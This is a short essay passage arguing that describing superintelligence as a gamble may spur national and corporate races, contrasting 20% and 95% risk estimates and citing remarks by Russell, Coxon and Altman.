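Talk of good odds could also encourage a race, because a politician who hears that superintelligence is a gamble may ask how to win it. Suppose a government expects a rival country to build superintelligence whatever it does. If it thinks the risk is 20%, getting there first offers an 80% chance of enormous power, and staying out barely makes its own people safer. If it thinks the risk is 95%, it has only a 5% chance of gaining anything by getting there first, so its best hope is to persuade the rival that both should stop.

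But people who hear the word "gamble" don't always think of the prize. Russell compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, in which the player wins nothing except survival, and Coxon's phrase "gambling with our lives" alarmed millions of people. The word is more likely to do harm when the speaker also describes the winnings, as company leaders usually do. Gloomier odds don't always deter people either. Altman said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime, and he helped found OpenAI the same year.
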